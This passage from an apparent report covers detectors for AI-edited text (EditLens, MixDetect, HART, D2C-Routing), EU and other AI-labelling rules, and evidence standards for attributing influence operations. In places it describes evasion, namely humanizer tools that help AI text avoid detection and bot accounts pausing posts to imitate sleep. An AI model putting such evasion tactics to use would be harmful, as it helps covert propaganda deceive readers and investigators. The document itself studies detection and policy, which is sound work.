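Shan and colleagues also question whether human, edited and generated texts belong on one scale. A simple classifier using 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length, separated AI-edited from fully generated texts with an AUROC of 0.98, but edited from human texts with only 0.80. EditLens scored 0.85 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. Editing also moved some of the style features in the opposite direction from generation, which suggests that it isn't just a weaker form of generation.

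### MixDetect: a score for every word

*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on the EditLens texts to find the edited words. Software lined up each original with its edited version and scored every word in the edited version. Words kept from the original scored 0, inserted words scored 1, and substituted words scored in between, depending on how much the meaning had changed.

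From the final text alone, MixDetect predicts whether AI edited each word and how large the change was. Averaging the predictions gives three figures for the whole text:

S = Q × M

Q is the share of words that AI edited, M is the average size of those edits, and S, the overall amount of editing, is Q times M. If a chatbot lightly polishes 60% of an article's words, with an average edit of 0.2, S is 0.12. S is also 0.12 if the chatbot heavily rewrites 15% of the words, with an average edit of 0.8. The heavy rewrite might be one new paragraph accusing a minister of theft. An analyst could not find that paragraph from S, but might find it from the scores for individual words.

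MixDetect scores the words in the final text, so it can't mark deletions. If a chatbot cut a minister's denial from an article, the scores would not show it, even though that could be the most misleading edit in the article.

On the EditLens test texts, MixDetect located edited words with an AUROC of 0.885. It was less good at judging the size of an edit. For substituted words, its estimates correlated with the measured change at only 0.38. It did distinguish AI editing from human revision. In a test on 86 essays, people's first and second drafts both scored about 0.01 on average, while AI-edited versions averaged 0.59.

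### HART: where the content and the wording came from

In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) considered the source of a text's content separately from the source of its wording. Their scheme, HART, has four categories, which the table applies to an invented paragraph about the port contract from the earlier example.

| Category | Source of the content | Source of the wording | The paragraph |
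|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Person | Person | The retired sailor writes: "They sold our harbour and nobody asked us that fish there. My berth goes in spring." |
| AI-polished | Person | Model | A chatbot corrects his text: "The council sold the harbour without consulting local fishermen. I will lose my berth in the spring." |
| Humanized AI text | Model | Person | The operator gets arguments from a chatbot and puts them in her own words: "Foreign owners, higher fees, no more small boats. Is that what we voted for?" |
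| Fully AI | Model | Model | The operator pastes in the chatbot's text: "The contract threatens local livelihoods by placing port fees under foreign control." |

HART treats AI content as high-risk because it may be false or biased, and AI wording alone as low-risk. But "AI content" means only that the model developed the argument. Even in the last two rows, the operator decided what the paragraph should argue.

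To build the collection, the researchers had models polish human essays, paper introductions, stories and news articles, and write new texts from the same titles or prompts. They then had some of the AI texts reworded to seem more human. To detect AI content, they had GPT-4o reduce each text to a plain summary, then ran an existing detector on both the summary and the original. This raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.855 on English texts, but it reached only 0.587 on Arabic news.

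In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether a human or a model supplied a text's content from how its clauses fit together. Human writers more often attributed statements to a source, while models more often elaborated on their previous statements. These patterns largely remained when a model edited human text or a human edited model text. They may be less useful for CopyCop, whose operators told the model not to mention other media, because removing a reporter's attributions could make human content look like AI content.

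### D2C-Routing

*D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 11,200 texts from the English part of HART. The detector predicts the source of the content and the source of the wording separately, then combines the two predictions to assign the text to one of the four categories. It judges content by clues such as how often the same people and things recur, and wording by vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation.

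At a false positive rate of 1%, the strongest version detected 86% of texts on average across categories. Humanized AI text was among the hardest categories, at 79%. A simpler version recognized the AI content in 95% of these humanized texts but the human wording in only 64%.

The two predictions may not measure content and wording. When Chen and colleagues swapped the clues, using vocabulary for the content prediction and recurring names for the wording prediction, the detector worked about as well. They acknowledge that their results don't show they assigned the clues correctly.

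In political writing, the distinction between content and expression is sometimes doubtful. If a chatbot polishing an article changes "government" to "regime", for example, it changes the article's accusation as well as its wording. Another recent detector, *Triospect* (2026), also assumes that researchers can separate a text's content from its expression.

### Unfamiliar texts

The table compares macro-F1 scores, which combine the share of texts in each category that a detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. A perfect detector scores 1.

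| Detector | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar kind of text | Unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens, best version, three categories | 0.904 | 0.866 (emails) | 0.850 |
| EditLens, smaller public version, three categories | 0.881 | 0.674 (emails) | 0.860 |
| MixDetect, three categories | 0.916 | 0.865 (emails) | 0.893 |
| D2C-Routing, four categories | About 0.90 | 0.556 (news) | – |

Bao, Ren and colleagues produced the figures for the smaller EditLens. Its drop in performance on emails matters because someone who downloads a detector may not get the version with the best published results.

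The result for news is more worrying for investigators of influence operations, because many of the operations' articles imitate news. When the researchers trained D2C-Routing only on essays, paper introductions and stories, its score on news fell to 0.556. Similarly, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector by Li and colleagues had an average detection rate of 83% on familiar kinds of text but 44% on news when that genre was new to it. Without retraining, D2C-Routing failed almost completely on a different collection of mixed texts, with a macro-F1 of 0.226.

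### Who made the training edits

Models made almost all the edits that these detectors learned from. EditLens's training set contains human texts that one model edited in a single pass, and MixDetect uses the same set. For HART, five annotators edited 50 AI texts each, or 250 in total, and changed more than half of each text. The D2C-Routing data include 1,015 texts with AI content and supposedly human wording, and people can have edited at most 250 of these, about a quarter. Most of the others probably came from commercial tools that imitate human wording to help AI text avoid detection.

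Tests on AI drafts edited by people give some idea of how well the detectors' training transfers to such texts. In the parts of Beemo that Thai and colleagues used, human editing lowered the EditLens score for 88.9% of texts. Across all of Beemo, editing lowered the MixDetect score for only 66% to 70% of texts, depending on the version. In a separate collection edited by professional writers, it lowered the MixDetect score for 78% to 97%.

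An article edited only to remove its em dashes, like Trolling Stone's, should still score close to fully AI, which would be correct. No Bell's articles are harder to place on the scale because the manager's edits went back through ChatGPT. EditLens scores rose with each of five successive AI edits to a human text, but no person changed the text between rounds. Li and colleagues also left longer sequences of edits for later research.

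### Short posts and translations

The public demo of *EditLens* has a recommended minimum of 50 words, and many social media comments are shorter. D2C-Routing also did worse on short texts, with an average detection rate of 69% on the shortest quarter of its test texts and 89% on the longest. Short comments like those from Fish Food would be a poor fit for either detector. Bogus Bylines' replies to Iran International were also short, and they were in Persian, while both detectors were trained on English.

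Judging a detector's accuracy on translated text first requires deciding what counts as a change by AI. When ChatGPT translated Trolling Stone's articles from Russian, it chose every Spanish word but may have added no claims. A word-by-word measure would presumably count the whole article as AI. A measure based on meaning might show little change, if it could compare the two languages. HART would classify the article as human content in AI wording, provided that a person wrote the Russian version. LKM's reworked news doesn't obviously fit any of HART's categories, since it could combine a reporter's facts with the operator's slant.

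### Fairer rules

Thai and colleagues argue that graded scores would allow fairer rules. A professor could permit AI proofreading but forbid AI-generated essays, and a publisher could set a different limit. Someone who uses AI only for light corrections would be less likely to be accused of having it write the text.

The figures from Shan and colleagues partly support this. EditLens classed only 1.1% of grammar-corrected texts as fully AI, so a rule against fully generated articles would rarely catch a journalist who had only her grammar fixed. But it also classed 37.5% of texts edited for clarity as fully AI, so the rule could catch many honest contributors who asked a chatbot to make an article clearer. Their risk would depend partly on which chatbot they used.

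Some of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Three of the four EditLens authors are affiliated with Pangram Labs, which makes the commercial detector Pangram, and graded rules would create demand for graded detectors. The EditLens team also prepared the texts used to compare EditLens with its rival GPTZero. However, the paper reports that Pangram's own yes-or-no detector did worse than EditLens. The team also released its data and models for non-commercial use, which let other researchers find the weaknesses on emails and edits by Llama.

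### A reliable percentage and deceit

Even an accurate percentage would not show whether a text was deceptive. The sailor's polished letter and an Ervin B. Hoskins column might both score 30%. A forged letter that someone wrote without AI would score zero, and HART would put it in the category with the least AI risk. Chen and colleagues similarly say that their labels describe how researchers produced a text "rather than a person's intent or honesty".

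The scores may be more useful for large collections. Relevant Audience, a marketing site, reports that the Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on almost half a million webpages. Pew found signs of AI writing or editing on about 10% of the English-language pages it sampled in July 2026, but warned that the method can't label any single page.

An investigator could similarly plot a website's average score over time. At DCWeekly, a jump on September 20, 2023 would have suggested that the operators had started rewriting articles with AI, even if many individual scores were wrong. An honest newspaper that started using a chatbot that day would show a similar jump.

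## The EU labelling rule and its exception for edited text

Since August 2, 2026, the difference between correcting a text and rewriting it has had legal consequences in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires AI companies to mark the text their systems produce, except for light corrections. It also requires some people who publish such text to tell readers that AI was involved, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for it.

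### Marks for software and labels for readers

Paragraph 2 of the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format so that people can detect them as AI output. For ordinary text, this mostly means a watermark. A provider is exempt to the extent that its system only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

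Paragraph 4 applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system in their work. They must tell readers when they use AI to generate or manipulate a text that informs the public about a matter of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The deployer and the publisher can be different parties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a newspaper whose editors write with AI is a deployer. A newspaper that only prints an outside contributor's AI-written column appears not to be one, because it had no authority over how the contributor used AI. The same goes for a social platform that hosts a post. A client that orders an advertisement and leaves the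 use of AI to the agency isn't a deployer either. By that reasoning, LKM, the French agency with the fake news sites, would have to label its articles, while the unknown customers who ordered them might have no duty to do so.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt too. The retired sailor could publish his letter about the port contract without a label even if a chatbot had written every word. A freelancer who did the same for a fee could not rely on that exemption.

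### Dates and penalties

The EU amended the AI Act days before Article 50 took effect. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27 and delayed some of the Act's key obligations (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Article 50 got only a short grace period, which gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2 until December 2 to start marking their output (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). That period has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

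The publishers' duty had no grace period, and it covers text generated before August 2 but published later. CopyCop's French articles from 2025 and Trolling Stone's articles in Argentina appeared before the rule took effect. Some articles by the Iranian operation's fake journalists appeared as late as October 2026, so the rule could apply to any of those aimed at EU readers.

Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

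### Where correction ends and rewriting begins

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, with small improvements to grammar, readability, quality or format. Editing goes beyond this when it materially changes a text's meaning, style or intent. Grammar correction and minor polishing therefore need no mark, but summaries do, as do paraphrases that change the original's style, structure and meaning. The marking duty also covers output that mixes AI text with human writing.

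The word "style" makes this line hard to draw. If a chatbot corrects six spelling mistakes in the sailor's letter, the result plainly needs no mark. If he asks it to make the letter sound like a newspaper column, his argument stays the same but the style changes, so the provider probably has to mark it. Many requests, such as to "improve" a paragraph, fall in between, and the Commission leaves them to be assessed case by case. Nobody will assess every chatbot reply, but a watermark roughly matches the legal distinction anyway, because it is weaker in text the model barely changed.

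More surprisingly, the Commission lists AI translations among the edits that need no mark, although the model generates every word of a translation. A provider could therefore comply without marking articles like those ChatGPT translated for Trolling Stone.

Publishers of a translation may still have to label it. One of the Commission's examples of the publishers' exception is a translated article that a person has reviewed, which implies that an unreviewed translation would need a label. The law may therefore require a publisher to label a translation without requiring the provider to add the mark that could reveal a missing label.

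Paragraph 4 has no exception for standard editing. It covers anyone who "manipulates" a text with AI, and the guidelines on published text don't settle whether a grammar check counts. A professional blogger who has a chatbot correct her English might therefore have to label the article. She could probably avoid the label by checking the corrected article herself and publishing her name and contact details, since the Commission's definition of review doesn't require a second person.

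### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of a text, and must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or organisation can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, which includes checking the facts and whether the sources are trustworthy. Spelling checks, quick approval, review by another AI system and editorial policies that nobody applies don't count.

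The exception therefore depends on whether someone has checked the text. An editor who verifies every claim in a chatbot's draft has reviewed it, even if the wording stays the same. Rewriting most of the draft without checking any facts does not count as review. Even a perfect measurement of how much AI wording remains in an article would not show whether the exception applies.

The exception no longer applies if a colleague has a chatbot reword part of an article after an editor has approved it. A newsroom that uses AI to shorten approved articles would therefore have to review them again or label them.

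The second condition is editorial responsibility, which means a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission expects their identity and contact details to be easy to find.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lets media companies that already follow editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exception must have a policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review. They don't have to record the review of individual texts.

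For texts that need a label, the code offers a free icon with the letters "AI" and the word "generated" or "modified". Publishers may put it near the headline and may label only the part that AI wrote. The "modified" icon suits mixed text, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot rewrote one paragraph or most of the article. Signatories can choose whether to add that information.

### Who can look for a watermark

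A visible label would be easier to enforce if outsiders could test unlabelled articles. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 English words, and to provide a free way to detect their marks. Signatories can restrict plain-text detection to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, because its results are less reliable and could mislead the public.

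This should gradually give more outsiders access to the companies' detectors. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detection systems work together. Until then, an editor with a suspicious article may have to try each company's tool separately.

The code does not require detectors that work without a watermark, because its drafters judged the technology too immature to meet the law's quality requirements. Companies may offer such detectors only as an optional extra. They may also choose to keep searchable records of their systems' output, which would help identify lightly edited articles.

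### Four texts under the rule

The table applies the rule to four kinds of text from the earlier cases, as if each had appeared in an EU country today.

| Text | Who would owe a label | Would it carry a watermark? | Could an outsider tell that a label was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unedited machine rewrite on a fake news site | The site's operators | Not if they run their own model | Sometimes, from leaked prompts |
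| A lightly cleaned chatbot draft in a real newspaper | The operator who used the chatbot, unless someone properly reviewed the article | Probably, if the chatbot adds one | Only by finding out how the newspaper handled it |
| A human article that AI polished | Possibly the writer, depending on the changes and the review | Only if the AI changed a lot | Hardly ever |
| A comment from a fake account | The operator, if the comment expresses more than a reaction | Usually not, because it is too short | Only after finding out who runs the account |

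CopyCop is the clearest case. The AI Act applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output, and a French article condemning Emmanuel Macron is obviously meant for French readers. Because the operators run a Llama model on their own servers, they might also count as a provider and have to watermark the text as well as label it. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. But the operators won't add a watermark, and most of their French articles contain no obvious leak that would give them away.

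In the newspaper case, the operator who used the chatbot has the duty to label the text, and removing the long dashes from a draft is not review. But the rule's wording doesn't require the operator to do the review. If an honest editor checks the facts, approves the piece and takes responsibility for it, the covert operator may no longer have to disclose the use of AI.

A careful editor would often have found the fake author too. The Florida publisher who printed Ervin B. Hoskins's column simply trusted the organisation that had sent it. In the EU, that trust would be weak evidence of editorial control, which includes checking whether sources are trustworthy. But readers see only the printed column, so they can't tell whether the missing label is a violation. A watermark would show them that AI had been used on the text, but not what the editor did.

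Whether a polished article must be marked or labelled depends on its original draft, which outsiders don't have. If a person wrote the Iranian operation's English articles and ChatGPT corrected the grammar, the articles would need no mark and perhaps no label. If ChatGPT restructured them to suit an outlet's submission guidelines, the provider would probably have to mark them. The same requirements would apply to an honest freelancer who made the same requests.

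Comments raise a different problem, because whether they need a label can depend on who posts them. The European Commission excludes short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so "What a disgrace!" might need no label. Trolling Stone's comments accused Rolling Stone of bad journalism, which is an opinion on a subject of public debate. A paid operator would have to label such a comment, but a private reader who had a chatbot write the same words would not. Since the operation hides who runs the account, nobody can tell whether a required label is missing until they find that out.

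The AI Act places no general duty on platforms to fill this gap. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deceptive media among the measures that very large platforms may have to take against serious risks, but that provision covers images, audio and video, not text.

### The case for the exception

Editorial responsibility can be more useful to readers than a label because a publisher can retract a false article. In South Africa, where the EU rule does not apply, the Sunday Independent belatedly retracted the Manuel Godsin article about secret American aid to Orania. Readers would have learned from a label only that AI had helped to write the article, and the false claim would have stayed online. Bontcheva and colleagues likewise state that disclosure concerns a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

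The exception also protects newsrooms from intrusive inspections. Without it, an authority that suspected a missing label might demand drafts and chatbot conversations to find out how a reporter had written an article. These could identify confidential sources. The code's drafters seem to have had this in mind, since they specified that the rules on review must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources.

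There is also a practical argument for the exception. Many people use chatbots to edit their own writing, so if every article written or edited with AI needed a label, honest reporting and covert propaganda would often carry the same one. Readers would learn little from it, and the earlier experiment with labelled policy messages suggests that it wouldn't make the propaganda much less persuasive.

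### The case against it

Publishers can easily claim the exception, and their claims are hard to disprove. Those who follow the code don't have to record individual reviews, so a regulator may find a sensible policy and a named editor but no evidence that anyone read a particular article. The person who wrote the prompt can apparently also be the reviewer.

The number of articles a site publishes could sometimes expose a false claim that an editor checked them. A site with the daily output of DCWeekly, CopyCop's forerunner, and only one named editor would have trouble explaining how that editor had checked every article. Volume would not expose the same false claim by a site that publishes three articles a day.

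Fake publishers are a bigger problem. An operation that invents journalists can also invent an editor with a biography and an email address. This wouldn't satisfy the law, because no real person would hold responsibility, but the page would look much like a compliant small publisher's. The requirement to publish contact details still gives investigators something to check, as Godsin's biography did.

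The AI Act also covers operators outside the EU, but a European authority can hardly collect a fine from someone in Moscow whose name it doesn't know. LKM, by contrast, is a French company with assets and an address. If a similar firm published thousands of unreviewed AI articles today, an authority could demand an explanation and impose a fine without proving who had paid for the campaign. The rule is probably most useful against such contractors.

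Abolishing the exception would have little effect on operators who already hide far more than their use of AI. It would mostly add labels to the work of publishers who obey the law. Requiring a simple record of who approved each article, and when, would be a more promising change. An operation could forge those records, but a regulator could compare them with staff lists, working hours and publication times.

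### China and California

China's rules cover text more directly. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI services to add visible notices to generated text, for example at the beginning or end, and hidden labels to the metadata of files. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must look for hidden labels and warn readers about content that is AI-generated or suspected to be. The measures have no equivalent of the EU's exception for editorial review. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user responsible for labelling and keep records for at least six months. Text copied into a comment box loses its file's metadata, so platforms still depend heavily on users' honesty and on detectors. The measures are also aimed at services within China, so they are poorly suited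 to a campaign like the one against Sanae Takaichi, whose operators posted on foreign platforms and reportedly ran models on their own machines.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50, after lawmakers had postponed it. It applies to providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users. These providers must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible disclosure, and offer a free detection tool. The disclosure duties don't cover text, so the law wouldn't require a watermark or label on a Californian newspaper article written entirely by a chatbot.

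### Why some political creators disclose AI use

Some people make their use of AI obvious even when no law like Article 50 requires it. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, studied this in *Generative Propaganda*, a working paper with the same title as the DCWeekly study. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against online manipulation. In India they also interviewed creators, such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

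The Indian creators often made AI use obvious to reduce the risk of legal trouble or damage to their reputations. Some added labels or watermarks, but more often the pictures simply looked like cartoons or were too perfect to be real. Many also praised a candidate instead of attacking one. Most of these creators wanted to persuade people, and they could do that without convincing anyone that the scenes were real.

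This evidence is limited because creators who use AI deceptively have good reason not to admit it in an interview, and because the researchers recruited many participants through other participants, which can leave out people on the margins. The reasons are still plausible because they depend on ordinary self-interest. For example, a consultant who works under her own name can lose clients or end up in court.

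Covert operators have less to fear, because an invented journalist has no reputation outside the operation and the person behind him may live in a country that won't prosecute. Daepp and colleagues describe social pressure as a restraint on people inside a country and warn that it does little to stop operations that cross borders and languages. Even honest creators also have fewer ways to make AI use obvious with text than with video. Viewers can tell that a cartoonish video of a politician isn't real, but a well-written article by a chatbot looks like any other article, so its readers depend on an explicit label.

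An operation can also disclose its use of AI and still deceive people. Some of the cartoons in the campaign against Takaichi carried AI marks, so viewers could tell that the pictures were made with AI, but not that they belonged to a covert campaign.

### Early evidence on compliance

It is too early to tell how well publishers follow the EU rule. Their duty to label took effect four months ago, and the grace period for marking ended only this week. No systematic count of missing labels seems to exist, and one would be difficult to make. A researcher could estimate how many unlabelled news articles contain AI text, but would then have to ask each publisher which of those articles an editor had reviewed.

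The best available figures show only who has promised to comply. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The signatories include providers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the makers of the best-known chatbots have accepted the watermarking rules.

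The European Commission names Bulgari, Fastweb, Getty Images, Iberdrola, Lenovo and Lufthansa as examples of organisations that signed the section on labelling. None of these is a newspaper, but newspapers aren't necessarily ignoring the law, because the Commission gave only a few examples and media companies can use the exception without signing. The list of signatories is therefore very little help in learning about the articles in which an influence operation would most like to appear.

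## Standards of evidence for naming who is behind an operation

A publisher can follow every labelling rule in the EU and still hide who paid for an article. Readers learn who paid only if an investigator finds out and tells them. Companies, governments, journalists and researchers publish such findings, but they have no common standard of proof. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) called the public standards inconsistent, and phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" can still mean anything from sympathy with the Kremlin to a contract with it.

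### What the published standards require

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), written for two centres that support NATO and EU countries, sets out a framework that Microsoft adapted for its own model. The framework divides evidence into technical traces (such as who registered a web domain), behaviour (such as which accounts share each other's posts) and context (the content, its language and timing, and who would benefit). Each kind can come from open sources, a company's private data or secret intelligence. Investigators also have to consider whether naming someone is lawful and proportionate.

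The framework sets no minimum amount of evidence for naming who is behind an operation. It is a grid that shows the evidence for a finding, and investigators can grade each box separately. In one worked example, a researcher investigates a group that spreads vaccine disinformation and traces the group to a public relations company. The evidence on who owns the web domain gets a high grade, and the evidence from the accounts' behaviour and content gets a medium one.

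Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, tested the framework on campaigns about Ukraine and added a firmer rule that a robust attribution needs independent signs from at least two kinds of evidence. They also separate three conclusions that press reports often blur, listed here from weakest to strongest: that the operators are based in Russia, that they are associated with a Russian organisation, and that the organisation was acting for the government.

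| Approach | What it requires | What it lets an investigator conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pamment and Smith's framework | Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, plus a legal and ethical check | Anything from a country of origin to named people, depending on the evidence |
| EU exposure matrix | Evidence of a channel's ties to a state, or of consistent behaviour in the state's favour | How close the channel is to the state |
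| VIGINUM's criteria | A threat to France's fundamental interests, clearly false or misleading content, artificial spread and foreign involvement | That an operation is foreign digital interference |
| Meta's policy | False identities at the centre of the operation, and methods for avoiding detection or seeming authentic | That the operation broke Meta's rules, and that it is foreign if the operators and their audience are in different countries |
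| Intelligence confidence levels | An explicit judgement of how good the evidence is | How far to rely on a claim, whatever it is |

In March 2025, the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, introduced its matrix, which sorts channels into four groups: official state channels, state-controlled outlets, state-linked channels that hide their connection to a state, and state-aligned channels with no established connection. A site can repeat Russian claims simply because its owner believes them, so "state-aligned" is not an accusation, though it is easy to misread as one. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China. The remaining incidents, about 350, had no named actor.

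The French agency VIGINUM takes its criteria from a French decree. The decree covers both foreign states and foreign non-state bodies, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The agency can therefore establish foreign interference without accusing a government, and attribution to a foreign power is a later step. According to the French think tank IRIS (2026), four major campaigns that VIGINUM had recently characterised involved both state and non-state actors.

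Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* sets rules for conduct, whatever the posts are about. An earlier version had a separate category for operations attributable to a government, but Meta has dropped it, along with a requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The remaining test is where the operators are located, so a Canadian marketing firm posing as American voters could count as foreign interference, just as a Russian intelligence unit could.

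These differences would matter for Ervin B. Hoskins, the fake columnist in the Iranian operation. His accounts pointed to the Middle East and addressed Americans under a false identity, which fits Meta's definition well. If the United States used VIGINUM's criteria, his columns might not count as clearly misleading, because one-sided opinion isn't necessarily false. AI use would make no difference under either test, because none of the five approaches treats it as a criterion. The word "automated" in the French decree refers to how content spreads.

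Intelligence analysts usually judge separately how likely a claim is and how good the evidence behind that estimate is. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with a single anonymous tip might think it 80% likely that a company ran a campaign, but have low confidence in that estimate.

Public reports on influence operations often merge probability and confidence, and they use different words for the same probability. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of several scales, a 70% probability is "high confidence" on Microsoft's scale but only "medium" in STIX, a format that security analysts use to exchange data. A reader who sees the word without the scale can't tell what probability it represents.

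### What each kind of evidence can show

The table applies the three attribution questions to the kinds of evidence in the earlier cases.

| Evidence | Was a model used? | Which model? | Who ran or ordered the operation? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sometimes, but less often after editing | Rarely, unless a watermark or leaked prompt survives | Weak clues, such as the writer's first language | Yes, apart from most watermarks |
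| Provider records | Yes, for that provider's models | Yes, for that provider's models | Often the users' country, sometimes their employer, rarely the client | Almost never |
| Account behaviour | No | No | Which accounts probably belong together | Partly, while the accounts are online |
| Infrastructure | Only if a site's code or files reveal it | Occasionally | Who runs the sites | Mostly |
| Money | Only through bills for AI services | The provider at most | Who paid, and sometimes for what | Only if records leak or a court releases them |
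| Internal documents | Yes, if they describe the work | Yes, if they name the model | Often strong evidence, if genuine | Only if someone publishes them |
| Witnesses | Yes, if they saw the work | Yes, if they used the model | Who hired them, though perhaps under a false name | Yes, if they speak publicly |

Payment records and internal documents are the strongest evidence of who the client is, but outsiders seldom see either. Infrastructure is usually the best evidence that anyone can check, as long as investigators don't rely on a single match. A Russian website in the study by Smith and colleagues shared its IP address with about 1,700 others, most of them presumably unrelated. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for sites that helped RT get around EU sanctions, it required at least two technical links to RT, such as a shared IP address and the same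 Google Analytics account.

Two pieces of evidence also count separately only if they have different origins. If ten newspapers repeat a platform's finding, for example, there is still only one finding. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Nineteen made an attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, and ten added their own evidence to somebody else's. In one of the reports, Graphika said it couldn't verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence because it lacked the evidence.

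### CopyCop, graded claim by claim

CopyCop left almost every kind of evidence in the table, and the claims about it deserve different grades.

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model produced the articles that contain leaked prompts | Text | Very high |
| A model produced most of the network's other news rewrites | Text and the volume of output | High for the network, lower for any one article |
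| By 2025 the model was a version of Llama 3 | John Mark Dougan's code and remarks, with some support from the text | Moderate |
| Dougan ran many of the sites | Infrastructure, his own statements and hacked messages | High |
| A Moscow think tank funded him | Hacked messages | Fairly high |
| The GRU directed the operation | A payment record, and press reports about the man who sent it | Moderate at most |

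It is easier to establish who ran these websites than which model they used. An investigator doesn't have to establish machine origin, model and actor in that order.

The claims about money depend heavily on the hacked data. The hackers probably wanted to embarrass the Russian propagandist they targeted, and they could have added forged documents. CORRECTIV's checks on samples make it unlikely that the whole set is fake, but they can't rule out a few forgeries.

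Even a genuine payment doesn't show how closely the state was involved. Smith and colleagues measure this with a scale by the cyber security researcher Jason Healey. A state-shaped operation gets some support from officials, such as informal coordination. In a state-coordinated one, the government gives outsiders technical or tactical help, often covertly. In a state-ordered one, it commands them. If the man who paid for CopyCop's websites was acting for the GRU, the operation was probably at least state-coordinated. Calling it state-ordered would require evidence of command, such as written instructions.

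### Accounts that post less and appear to sleep

Editing an article doesn't change how the accounts that share it behave, which is one reason Meta could identify so many networks that used AI. But operators can change their accounts' behaviour too. Gabriel Ferriol, then head of VIGINUM, told Opexnews that his analysts looked for accounts that are active around the clock, post ten tweets in three minutes or react mechanically to another account. These are signs of automation, and some are becoming rarer.

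Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company, which sells this kind of analysis, counted accounts that posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. Their posting volume fell by half over the period. Accounts on both sides posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went silent for a long stretch each day, as a person does at night.

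Automation is harder to spot when an account posts less often. Suppose a program posts at random times around the clock. With 12 posts a day, the chance that it posts nothing during a given seven-hour night is (17/24)¹², or about 1.6%. With six posts a day, the chance is about 13%. An investigator can compensate by watching for longer, because a random poster will almost never skip the same seven hours ten days in a row, but this doesn't help if the operator has programmed the gap.

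The study can't show how well such imitation works, because Two Six's software had to recognise an account before counting it. The software's average precision was 86% and its average recall was 83%, so 14% of the accounts it flagged were mistakes, and it missed 17% of those it should have flagged. Recall is harder to trust than precision because nobody has a complete list of covert accounts to test against, so the best imitators may be missing from both the test and the results.

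The evidence of AI use is indirect. Two Six concluded that operators were probably using AI for translation, partly because pro-Russian accounts now used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024. Ordinary translation software or more multilingual staff could produce the same change. Changes at X, or a move to platforms the study didn't cover, could also explain the fall in volume without a new strategy.

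How accounts relate to each other may be harder to disguise than how often they post. Each year the company found about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers, which supplied much of the original material for the others. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% for the whole group. An account can pause its posts to imitate a person's sleep and still repeat the same few sources every week. A sincere supporter of Russia might also repeat those sources, so an investigator would still want a technical link before calling the account part of an operation.

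Two Six has a commercial reason to report that adversaries are getting cleverer, because that makes expert detection more valuable. It offers its full report and methods only on request. But it doesn't attribute the accounts to the Russian or Chinese government, and it emphasises a finding that a firm trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to emphasise: the typical account got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts.

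### OpenAI and the argument over data centres

OpenAI had a more direct interest in a case it published in June 2026. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. One group, which the company named Data Center Bandwagon, produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, often in the voices of invented Americans. OpenAI needs many data centres, so it benefits if the public distrusts arguments against them.

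Its evidence was much better for some claims than for others:

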